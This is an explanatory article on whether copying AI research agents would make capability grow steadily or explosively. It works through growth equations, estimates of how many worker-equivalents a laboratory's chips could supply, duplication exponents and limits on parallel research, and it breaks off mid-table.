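# Whether copying AI systems would make capability grow steadily or explosively

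## What copying an AI means and which growth curves are in dispute

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and economists have asked how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once AI systems could do AI research themselves. Part of the answer depends on copying, because a company with one AI system capable of this research could run thousands of copies at once and set them all to work on its successor. The copies might add to progress as extra staff would, so that it speeds up and then holds steady. Or they might produce more and better AI researchers, which in turn produce still more, so that growth keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit. Weak forms of this loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, lists cases in which engineers used AI to find better training methods, design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices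 and help write the code of new AI systems.

### Training, inference and copies

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjust the weights a little, and repeat. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model. A computer combines a question or task with the weights, which no longer change, and calculates an answer.

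A copy of an AI is one running instance of a trained model. The model's skills are stored in its weights, which are a file. Once training ends, an engineer can load that file onto a second set of chips, or a thousandth, and every instance will have the same trained skills. Nobody can read a human researcher's skills out of their brain, so a second researcher needs about twenty years of school and university, then some years of practice.

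Copying is quick, but each copy still needs chips for inference, so the number of copies a laboratory can run depends on how many chips it has and how much computing each copy uses. Research can reduce the computing each copy uses by improving software efficiency, written A, which is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing yields. If better software doubles A, the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

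A hypothetical laboratory has 100 human researchers and buys enough chips to raise its research labour, human and AI together, to the equivalent of 10,000 people. It then gets 10,000 researcher-years of work each year instead of 100, for a total of 50,000 after five years. If the owners later buy more chips, the total grows faster, but the extra copies come from the budget, not from the copies' own research. In this case, called the sum of copies, someone outside sets the number of copies, and the copies' work accumulates without creating more of them.

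If the copies' research raises software efficiency, the same chips can run more copies, which raise efficiency again. If each round raises efficiency enough, the growth rate rises so fast that A reaches infinity in the equation at a finite date. This is called a blow-up, or hyperbolic growth. Feedback alone does not guarantee a blow-up, because each round may produce a smaller gain than the one before. A blow-up in the equation also does not mean that anything real becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinite value as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier point, though it could still match very well until then.

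Copies can also become faster or smarter instead of more numerous. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes an "intelligence explosion" from a "speed explosion" and points out that either could happen without the other. He mentions in a footnote that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff also considered a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, which is the case closest to copying.

### Three curves from one equation

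A single equation produces all the growth curves in the basic dispute:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A rises, and the constant k scales that rate. The exponent p (some papers write it as r) measures how strongly the present level of A affects further progress. At p = 0 the level has no effect, so A rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. At p = 1 it rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage increases as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. The table starts each curve at A = 1 with k = 0.1, so all three initially grow at 10 percent a year. The hyperbolic curve has p = 2.

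| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

After one year, nobody with ordinary data could tell these curves apart. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and the times in this endless series add up to only ten years. Solomonoff's 1985 argument had the same pattern. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, and they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the series ends after four years.

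An exponent above 1 does not make the blow-up an early one. For A starting at 1, the solution of the equation is

A = [1 − k(p − 1)t]^(−1/(p − 1))

and it becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. With k = 0.1, that is ten years for p = 2, a hundred years for p = 1.1 and a thousand for p = 1.01. Below 1, feedback is still at work but the percentage growth rate falls over time. At p = 0.5, for instance, A eventually grows like the square of the elapsed time. For AI research, p depends on how much parallel work overlaps and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Other equations give growth whose percentage rate rises for ever with no blow-up at all.

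Figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) show how much the choice of curve matters. A quantity that grows at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20. In a hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Exponential growth with the same first doubling would take 75 months to produce a thousandfold increase.

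Human population data provide at least one famous precedent for hyperbolic growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years and found a curve that typically missed them by about 7 percent. In the notation above, their p was about 2.01. The curve became infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. For a time it predicted population better than many demographers' projections did, but from about 1993 population fell behind it as birth rates dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion. The three scientists made their prediction tongue in cheek, as Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, and they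 expected some limit to intervene.

Both sides can cite population growth. A hyperbola fit it fairly well for a very long time, which shows that a real process can roughly follow such a curve, but the good fit did not show when it would fail. Thorstad argues from this case that anyone who predicts an explosion should give reasons to think fast growth will last, as well as evidence that it is under way.

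### A jump in speed is not a blow-up

People in this debate often mix up two independent questions: how much faster research goes when the copies arrive, and whether it then keeps accelerating.

Suppose the invented laboratory's 100 human researchers used to double its software efficiency once a year. With a hundred times the labour, the laboratory works only ten times as fast, because much of the work overlaps. Efficiency now doubles ten times a year, so it rises 1,024-fold in the first year and 1,024-fold again in the second. The curve is the same exponential as before, but ten times as fast. In the equation, k has gone up tenfold and p is still 1.

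A rival laboratory might instead get no jump. Its first doubling takes twelve months, as before, but each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before it (10.8 months, then 9.7, and so on). These times add up to 120 months, so this laboratory's curve blows up after ten years. At the end of the first year, its efficiency has only doubled. It overtakes the laboratory with the tenfold jump only a little more than two hours before the ten years are up, when each would have multiplied its efficiency by about 10^30. No real software could improve by anything close to that factor. The laboratory whose curve never blows up would therefore be far ahead for as long as either curve could describe a real laboratory.

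*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mainly argues that blow-ups are harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, but it makes the same point about risk. A tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of human-only progress into each year, and it would bring many of the dangers of an explosion even if the shape of the curve did not change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an older example from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson modelled an economy in which owners can freely turn computers into human-equivalent skilled labour by running emulations of human brains. He concluded that the world economy would double in a matter of months, far faster than it grows now, even without any machine cleverer than a person.

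### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for self-feeding growth in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and in a passage that Chalmers quotes, Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a reason to expect a better successor, but not to expect that the successor's own successor will be better by as much. In the paper's abstract, Good declined to guess on what principles the later machines would work.

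Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This requires each improvement to leave the next one at least as easy as the last. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 percent above the starting point. If every generation instead gained a full 10 percent, the twenty-fifth would be more than ten times as intelligent as the starting point, and growth would continue. That growth would be merely exponential if every generation took equally long. With the gain fixed at 10 percent, a blow-up would require the generations to get shorter.

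Yudkowsky treats the premise as an open question about returns and illustrates it with a nuclear reactor, where neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one in the next round, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor, the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return from each round therefore determines whether there is growth, and the length of a round strongly affects how fast it is.

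Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic position on which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Its reasons are that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, and that the easy discoveries come first. On the opposite position, which he also describes, the slow record of human progress may be a poor guide to what an AI could do. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software. Both are arguments about what the return might be, not measurements of it. Thorstad holds that the burden of proof lies with those who predict the explosion, since in most fields good ideas get harder to find.

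Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the units. Chalmers concedes that even if Good's argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Using software efficiency avoids most of this problem, because doubling A means running twice as many copies on the same chips. But such a model describes an explosion of labour, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, and leaves out gains in intelligence itself. The same paper treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

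### The questions that decide the matter

If we count copies instead of measuring intelligence, we can divide Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow into smaller questions, most with numerical answers. Each question builds on the answers to the earlier ones.

1. How many copies can a laboratory's chips run, and how do the copies compare with human researchers in speed and quality?
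2. How much of their work duplicates other work or has to wait for earlier results, and what have experiments with many AI agents found?
3. Does the copies' research raise software efficiency enough to pay for a next round at least as productive as the last? If it does not, the jump in speed may still be large, but software alone will not keep the acceleration going.
4. What does research need that more copies cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments?
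5. How much do faster chips, more chips and reinvested income add?
6. How long does each round take, and where does growth stop?
7. Do the data so far show acceleration?

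## Counting the copies, their speed and their quality

An AI model does its research by generating text, and a laboratory's chips can generate only so much text in a day. Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. A rough count of the workers that the chips can supply takes two divisions:

workers = (inference computing per day ÷ computing per token) ÷ tokens per human workday

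The first division gives the number of tokens the chips can generate in a day. The second adjusts for hours worked and output per hour. Chips run day and night, so a copy that did as much per hour as a person would complete three eight-hour workdays every 24 hours and count as three workers. A copy that needed three hours to do what a person does in one would count as one worker.

### An estimate for 2026

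Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, using figures from 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, which at realistic efficiency could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second approach started from usage. About 4 billion messages a day on OpenAI's ChatGPT, at 4,000 tokens each, come to 16 trillion tokens, and other customers add a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

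The number of tokens in a workday is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. By that measure, an eight-hour workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. Epoch AI combined the two conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

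We can update this figure by a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings to November 2026, estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. (An agent is a copy that can use tools and carry out long, multi-step tasks.) If OpenAI's inference capacity grew at that rate, and its models need as much computing per token as GPT-5 did, its chips can now generate about 87 trillion tokens a day.

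| Tokens per human workday | Basis | Workers in 2025 (19 trillion tokens a day) | Workers in 2026 (87 trillion tokens a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 80 million | 360 million |
| 800,000 | METR tasks, low token use | 24 million | 110 million |
| 8 million | METR tasks, high token use | 2.4 million | 11 million |

Scaling Epoch AI's estimate in the same way gives a median of about 32 million workers and an interval from about 2 million to 1.4 billion. OpenAI has probably kept its share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI finds that the company's spending on computing is growing threefold a year while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The assumption about model size is less certain. If a newer model needs three times as much computing per token, the number of workers falls to a third.

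Most of this capacity serves customers. If the company kept a tenth of it for its own research, it would have the equivalent of about 3 million workers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories together employ about 10,000 people, not all of whom are researchers.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on a personal blog, gives a very different estimate of only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. Each works 160 hours a month and generates 57.6 million tokens, or 2.9 million per eight-hour day, which is well inside the range from the METR tasks, so the disagreement is about the supply of tokens. The blog's total implies about 13 trillion tokens a day worldwide, less than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone a few months earlier. One of the blog's three methods is based on how many workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion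 a year would pay for, so it counts work that customers buy and leaves out chips that a company might switch to research.

Some earlier studies estimated the number of AI workers by dividing a stock of computing power by the computing power of a human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common figure, OpenAI's 2025 chips would have supplied only about 100,000 workers, roughly a seventieth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

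Memory can also limit how many copies run at once. A running agent keeps the text of its task so far in the chips' fast memory, which may fill up before the chips' computing capacity is used up. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the organisation's October 2026 estimate that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with leading models, or billions with efficient open ones. These figures count agents, which differ from worker-equivalents. At 01.me's rate of 100 tokens a second, one agent running without a break would generate 8.6 million tokens a day, equivalent to the output of one to eleven workers based on the METR tasks.

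### Why a copy is not yet a researcher

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson start their count of copies from the chips that trained the model. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Suppose a training run processes 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Training needs about three times as much computing per token as inference, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. At equal efficiency, the chips could therefore generate about 5 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 390,000 copies that each write ten words a second.

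Eth and Davidson put the number of copies of a leading early-2025 model at "probably hundreds of thousands" and expected many millions within a few years. They estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind, and that only a small minority of them work on the most advanced systems. If each copy could match a top researcher, AI would outnumber the leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. *Counting AGIs* quotes two earlier figures: an estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words a second, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed by about 2027.

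The effect of copying depends on what each copy can do. According to Forethought's report, the first AI able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The authors expect better software to reduce this computing time soon afterwards.

Current agents do some parts of research very well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude models try to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The best Claude model made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and it reports large remaining gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals. Anthropic's agents already run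 code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

Tests outside the company also show agents falling short of full workers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which human judges compare an agent's work on paid freelance projects with a professional's. Anthropic's Fable 5 equalled or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test first came out. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. The millions in the table are therefore workers only for the tasks that AI can already do, and adding more copies may not help with tasks that no copy can do.

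### Ten copies or one fast copy

A laboratory can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Ten copies at normal speed and one copy at ten times normal speed both do ten researcher-years of work in a year. If the work splits into ten equal, independent parts, both setups finish at the same time. But if a project has ten one-month steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the ten copies take ten months because the extra copies have nothing to work on, while the fast copy takes one month.

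Most projects lie somewhere in between. Suppose a share s of the work has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly. Then n ordinary copies need

s + (1 − s)/n

of the time that one ordinary copy would take. If half the work has to happen in order, ten ordinary copies need 55 percent of the time and a million need just over 50 percent. The single fast copy needs 10 percent.

Chips usually serve many copies together because they can then read the model's weights from memory once for the whole group. Serving fewer copies at a time makes each one faster, but the chips generate fewer tokens in total and each token costs more. Suppose one copy running ten times faster uses chips that could otherwise run 30 copies at normal speed. By the formula above, the fast copy and the 30 copies finish at the same time if about 7 percent of the work has to happen in order. If the share is larger, the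 fast copy finishes first.

Epoch AI has modelled how fast chips can run a common design in which every weight is used to generate every token. Its modelling suggests that a model with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed, and that doubling a model's speed requires chips to read their memory eight times as fast. Network delays between chips also seriously limit speed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* measures the trade-off between the number of agents and their speed on real hardware. It replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents the chips can serve per megawatt at a set speed. NVIDIA reports that, at one such speed, its GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, though this is the company's figure for its own product.

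Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5, at its ordinary price of $10 per million output tokens, would charge $1 to $10 for a task that takes a human an hour. Faster service costs more per token, but a new model may finish sooner without that surcharge. In simulations for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded more often than its predecessor on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task instead of about 75.

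Forecasters need to give both the number of copies and their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. But one copy could finish in about a week a chain of reasoning that would take a person a year. If every step depended on the last, 50 million people working at normal speed could not finish it any sooner than one person. Experiments would still take as long to run, because only the thinking gets faster.

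### Faster or more intelligent

More speed does not necessarily mean more intelligence. Chalmers distinguished speed explosions from intelligence explosions, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, worked out how the two would differ for the minds involved. He defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computing resources and an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of simulated people inside a computer. If the computer becomes faster and everything in the simulation speeds up equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Their society goes through more history in each outside year, but they do not become more intelligent.

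If the extra computing goes into more inhabitants instead, each one has as much computing as before, so individual intelligence stays bounded. The larger society may produce more inventions per year, and it might count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter doubts that this scales without limit, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

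Speeding up one mind while its surroundings stay the same gives it longer to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, but it also receives less new information per hour of its own time. A fast AI researcher waiting for an experiment to finish would be in that position. Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms, so the software loop could produce one only if he was wrong.

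### How many copies is a better researcher worth?

Counting copies alone leaves out gains in ability. Forethought's report includes them by counting an improvement in ability as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Using this definition requires an estimate of how large an improvement in ability is equivalent to a doubling of efficiency.

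Davidson converts gains in researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers in small steps. Suppose a laboratory replaces its researchers with people one standard deviation more productive, roughly the gap between an average researcher and one in the top sixth. Suppose also that this makes research 1.5 times as fast, just as tripling the staff would. Davidson assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the speed by another 1.5 and so counts as another tripling. A tenfold speed-up then takes about 5.7 standard deviations and counts as about 500 times as many researchers.

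Critics answer that no number of average researchers can equal a far better one. Someone who could memorise and understand the whole internet would approach problems in new ways, and might find easy discoveries where others see only hard ones. An AI more intelligent than anything before it could be in that position, and so could its successor. If so, figures on how research slows as a field adds people of ordinary ability would be a poor guide to the progress such AIs would make.

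Davidson concedes much of this. He expects better AIs to produce most of the progress, and he agrees that there is a limit to how much literal copies would help. His model uses extra copies mainly as a unit for measuring improvements in quality, and then assumes that more copies always help by the same proportion. He hopes that the errors in these two steps roughly cancel. His estimates of the conversion rate between quality and copies also vary. He assumed that ten times the effective training computing (computing adjusted for better methods) would make researchers' progress four times as fast, but a separate calculation based partly on a survey of laboratory researchers gave only 2.2 times.

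Developers' choices suggest that quality is worth a lot. According to Forethought's report, developers were far more excited by the step from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4 than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did much the same work as GPT-3.5 but faster and more cheaply. They face the same choice every year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so the same budget can buy many more copies of a system as capable as last year's, or fewer copies of a better one.

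The critics' argument also applies to agents that are worse than human researchers. If numbers cannot make up for ability, no number of agents without a researcher's judgement can do the work of one researcher, and counts in the millions overstate today's research labour. Davidson's method is most reliable for small differences between human researchers, which people can measure. For AI far below or far above the human range, the exchange rate between numbers and ability is a guess.

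### The invented laboratory

The rest of the calculation uses one invented laboratory, larger than those in the earlier examples. Its round numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The laboratory has 1,000 human researchers, who triple its software efficiency, A, each year, so A doubles about every 7.6 months. Then its AI learns to do their whole job, and the laboratory's existing chips run enough copies to bring its research labour to 100,000 researcher-equivalents. The number of chips stays fixed from then on.

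A large company could probably run enough copies to do the work of 100,000 researchers. If each researcher's workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, they would need 80 to 800 billion tokens a day, at most about 4 percent of the daily total Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. But if each copy needed a thousand seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, the same work would take 100 million copies running at human thinking speed, and the company might have to wait for better software.

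If A is 1 on the day of automation and the copies' research later raises it to 2, the same chips will supply 200,000 researcher-equivalents. Gains in the copies' quality also raise this number, by an amount that depends on how many of the original copies one better copy is judged to be worth.

Research labour has risen a hundredfold. If research also went a hundred times as fast, the laboratory would triple its software efficiency a hundred times in the first year, an absurd gain of about 5 × 10^47 times. Overlapping work would keep the speed-up below a hundredfold, as in the earlier example. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing. The duplication exponent,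 λ, measures how much the extra labour speeds up research after accounting for this overlap.

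## Discounting for duplicated work and work that must wait

How much researchers duplicate each other's work depends on how they choose what to work on. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each copy picks one at random to test without knowing what the others have picked. Ten copies will test nine or ten different ideas. A hundred copies will test about 63, and a thousand will test nearly all 100, so the last 900 copies add only about 37 ideas. If the copies divide up the list beforehand, a hundred of them can cover it, but the other 900 then have nothing to do until somebody thinks of new ideas.

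Dividing up a list also takes time. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 100,000 has about 5 billion. Large organisations avoid most of those conversations by splitting into groups with managers, but then one group's results reach the others late or not at all.

Even copies that coordinate perfectly must sometimes wait for each other's results. The earlier formula for the time that n copies need, turned upside down, gives their speed-up over one copy:

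speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project contains 1,000 days of work for one copy, of which 50 days (s = 5 percent) must be done in order and the rest can be split in any way. Ten copies finish in 145 days, about seven times as fast as one copy. A hundred copies finish in just under 60 days, and a thousand in about 51. However many copies there are, the project takes at least 50 days, so the speed-up never exceeds 20-fold.

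Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science as a whole. If AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, science speeds up by only about 65 percent, and infinitely fast AI would raise that to just 67 percent. He calls the analysis simplistic, partly because it holds the mix of bottlenecks fixed. Researchers can change that mix. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, points out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while drug trials stay slow. A laboratory could likewise favour projects that are easy to divide. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could build human-level AI, similarly argues that money speeds up research when researchers can try several approaches at once and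 test them quickly, but helps much less when each sub-problem depends on the solution to the last.

Some of the waiting is for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research when AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest. With unlimited computing, research capacity reaches at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is human labour and σ, the substitution elasticity, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI does 95 percent of the tasks and σ is near 0, the ceiling is 20 times what the people could do alone, just as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 it is 400 times. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the decisions in a project that are too new for an AI agent to handle without human judgement. In that model, the human effort a project needs either grows in proportion to the project's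 size or does not grow at all, with nothing in between.

The AI in the invented laboratory does the researchers' whole job, so tasks left to humans no longer limit progress. But its experiments still include steps that must be done in order.

### The usual discount

Most growth models do not treat collisions, meetings and waiting separately. They put all the losses into one number, the duplication exponent λ:

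research speed is proportional to (research labour)^λ

A hundred times the labour makes research a hundred times as fast when λ = 1, and no faster when λ = 0.

| λ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The invented laboratory has λ = 0.5, so its hundredfold rise in research labour makes research ten times as fast, and software efficiency triples about every five weeks instead of every year. If that pace held for a year, with no extra copies and no increase in difficulty, efficiency would rise about 59,000-fold. Under the same assumptions, the rise would be about a thousandfold at λ = 0.4 and about 10^15-fold at λ = 0.75. Values of λ that economists might consider fairly close therefore give very different results.

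The exponent discounts only parallel labour. If the laboratory got its hundredfold increase from ten times as many researchers, each thinking ten times as fast, the discount would apply to the number of researchers but not to their speed. Research would go about 32 times as fast, provided that experiments could keep up.

### Where the values of λ come from

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and describes it as conservative. The value comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much more research it now takes to keep technology improving at a steady rate. The essay also cites work by the economists Jones and Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5. One participant in online debates about AI forecasts used 0.4 as about the largest discount they had heard of.

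Some of the apparent duplication in human research may instead be a decline in researchers' average ability as a field grows, since the most able people tend to join first. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute about half of the measured loss to this decline. The hundred-thousandth copy of an AI is as able as the first, which suggests that λ for copies could be closer to 1. But copies of one model may keep choosing the same ideas, whereas human researchers bring different training and habits to a problem. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from human data.

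A deeper difficulty is that history gives very little information about λ by itself. The standard equation is

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research labour, A is the level of technology (for the laboratory, software efficiency), and β is the difficulty exponent, which measures how fast further improvements get harder to find. If technology grows at a steady percentage, S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, and therefore

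growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 give β = 3.1 if we assume λ = 1, and β = 2.4 if we assume λ = 0.75. If research labour grows at 4 percent a year, the first pair implies technology growth of 1.29 percent a year and the second 1.25 percent. The two pairs fit the past almost equally well, but a sudden hundredfold increase in labour would make research 100 times as fast if λ = 1 and only 32 times as fast if λ = 0.75.

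The estimates also come from an economy in which research labour grew by about 4 percent a year, and forecasters apply them to a jump of 10,000 percent. Evidence from software would be more relevant, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software research over time are uncommon. The laboratory's λ of 0.5 is an assumption near the low end of the values in use.

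### A limit on how much labour research can absorb

With any fixed λ above zero, enough labour can make progress arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.5, about 1.1 trillion researcher-equivalents would double the invented laboratory's software efficiency in ten minutes. Trammell argues that this cannot be right, and that the standard models of automated research all contain the same mistake.

His example is a robot factory whose engineers want to raise productivity. Adding more engineers with today's tools, however many, would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

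Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time, coordinate it and combine the results. One of his examples is the software Anthropic developed for running teams of agents. The research effort that counts is the smaller of the labour available and the labour that current parallelization technology can absorb.

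Suppose the invented laboratory's tools can support only 25,000 researcher-equivalents. The other 75,000 add nothing, and research goes five times as fast instead of ten. If the owners double the number of chips, research still goes only five times as fast. If the copies improve the tools until they can support 50,000, research goes about seven times as fast.

Trammell gives two reasons for the cap. First, experiments have serial depth, because a training run is partly a chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten a single run. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

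Running every possible experiment at once, which would avoid the need to wait, is physically impossible. Even if each weight of a model with 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

A cap may take effect gradually. Laboratories would probably hand out the most divisible tasks first, so each further batch of copies would have less useful work to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a curve like this in a footnote that credits Trammell with the point. Research speed rises only with the logarithm of research effort, and the curve has the same slope at today's level of effort as the usual formula with λ = 0.75. Ten million times the effort then makes research about 13 times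 as fast, compared with about 180,000 times under the usual formula. The essay acknowledges that its forecast of a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly right on this curve, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

We cannot easily tell from past research which curve is correct. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, the data used to estimate λ come mostly from times when the cap had no effect, and they contain little information about where the cap lies.

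### How fast the cap rises

The cap moves, because researchers can improve their tools for working in parallel. Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how quickly they do so:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the standard result survives, and an explosion that would have happened without the cap still happens on time.
2. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research labour, the explosion still comes, but it takes longer.
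3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

An equation from *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) can give rough estimates for these cases. The paper studies a laboratory that moves a growing share of its copies from research to other work, such as safety. Copies left idle for lack of useful tasks have the same effect in the equation, because they don't improve the software either.

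The number of copies on fixed chips rises in proportion to A. Suppose the labour that the laboratory can use rises as A^φ, where φ = 1 means that the cap keeps up with the copies. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. In the equation, A reaches infinity in finite time if φ is greater than 1/r, grows exponentially if φ equals 1/r, and grows by a falling percentage if φ is smaller. The paper's central value of r is about 1.39, which puts the threshold for φ at about 0.72.

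| φ | Usable labour when A has risen 10-fold | When A has risen 1,000-fold | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
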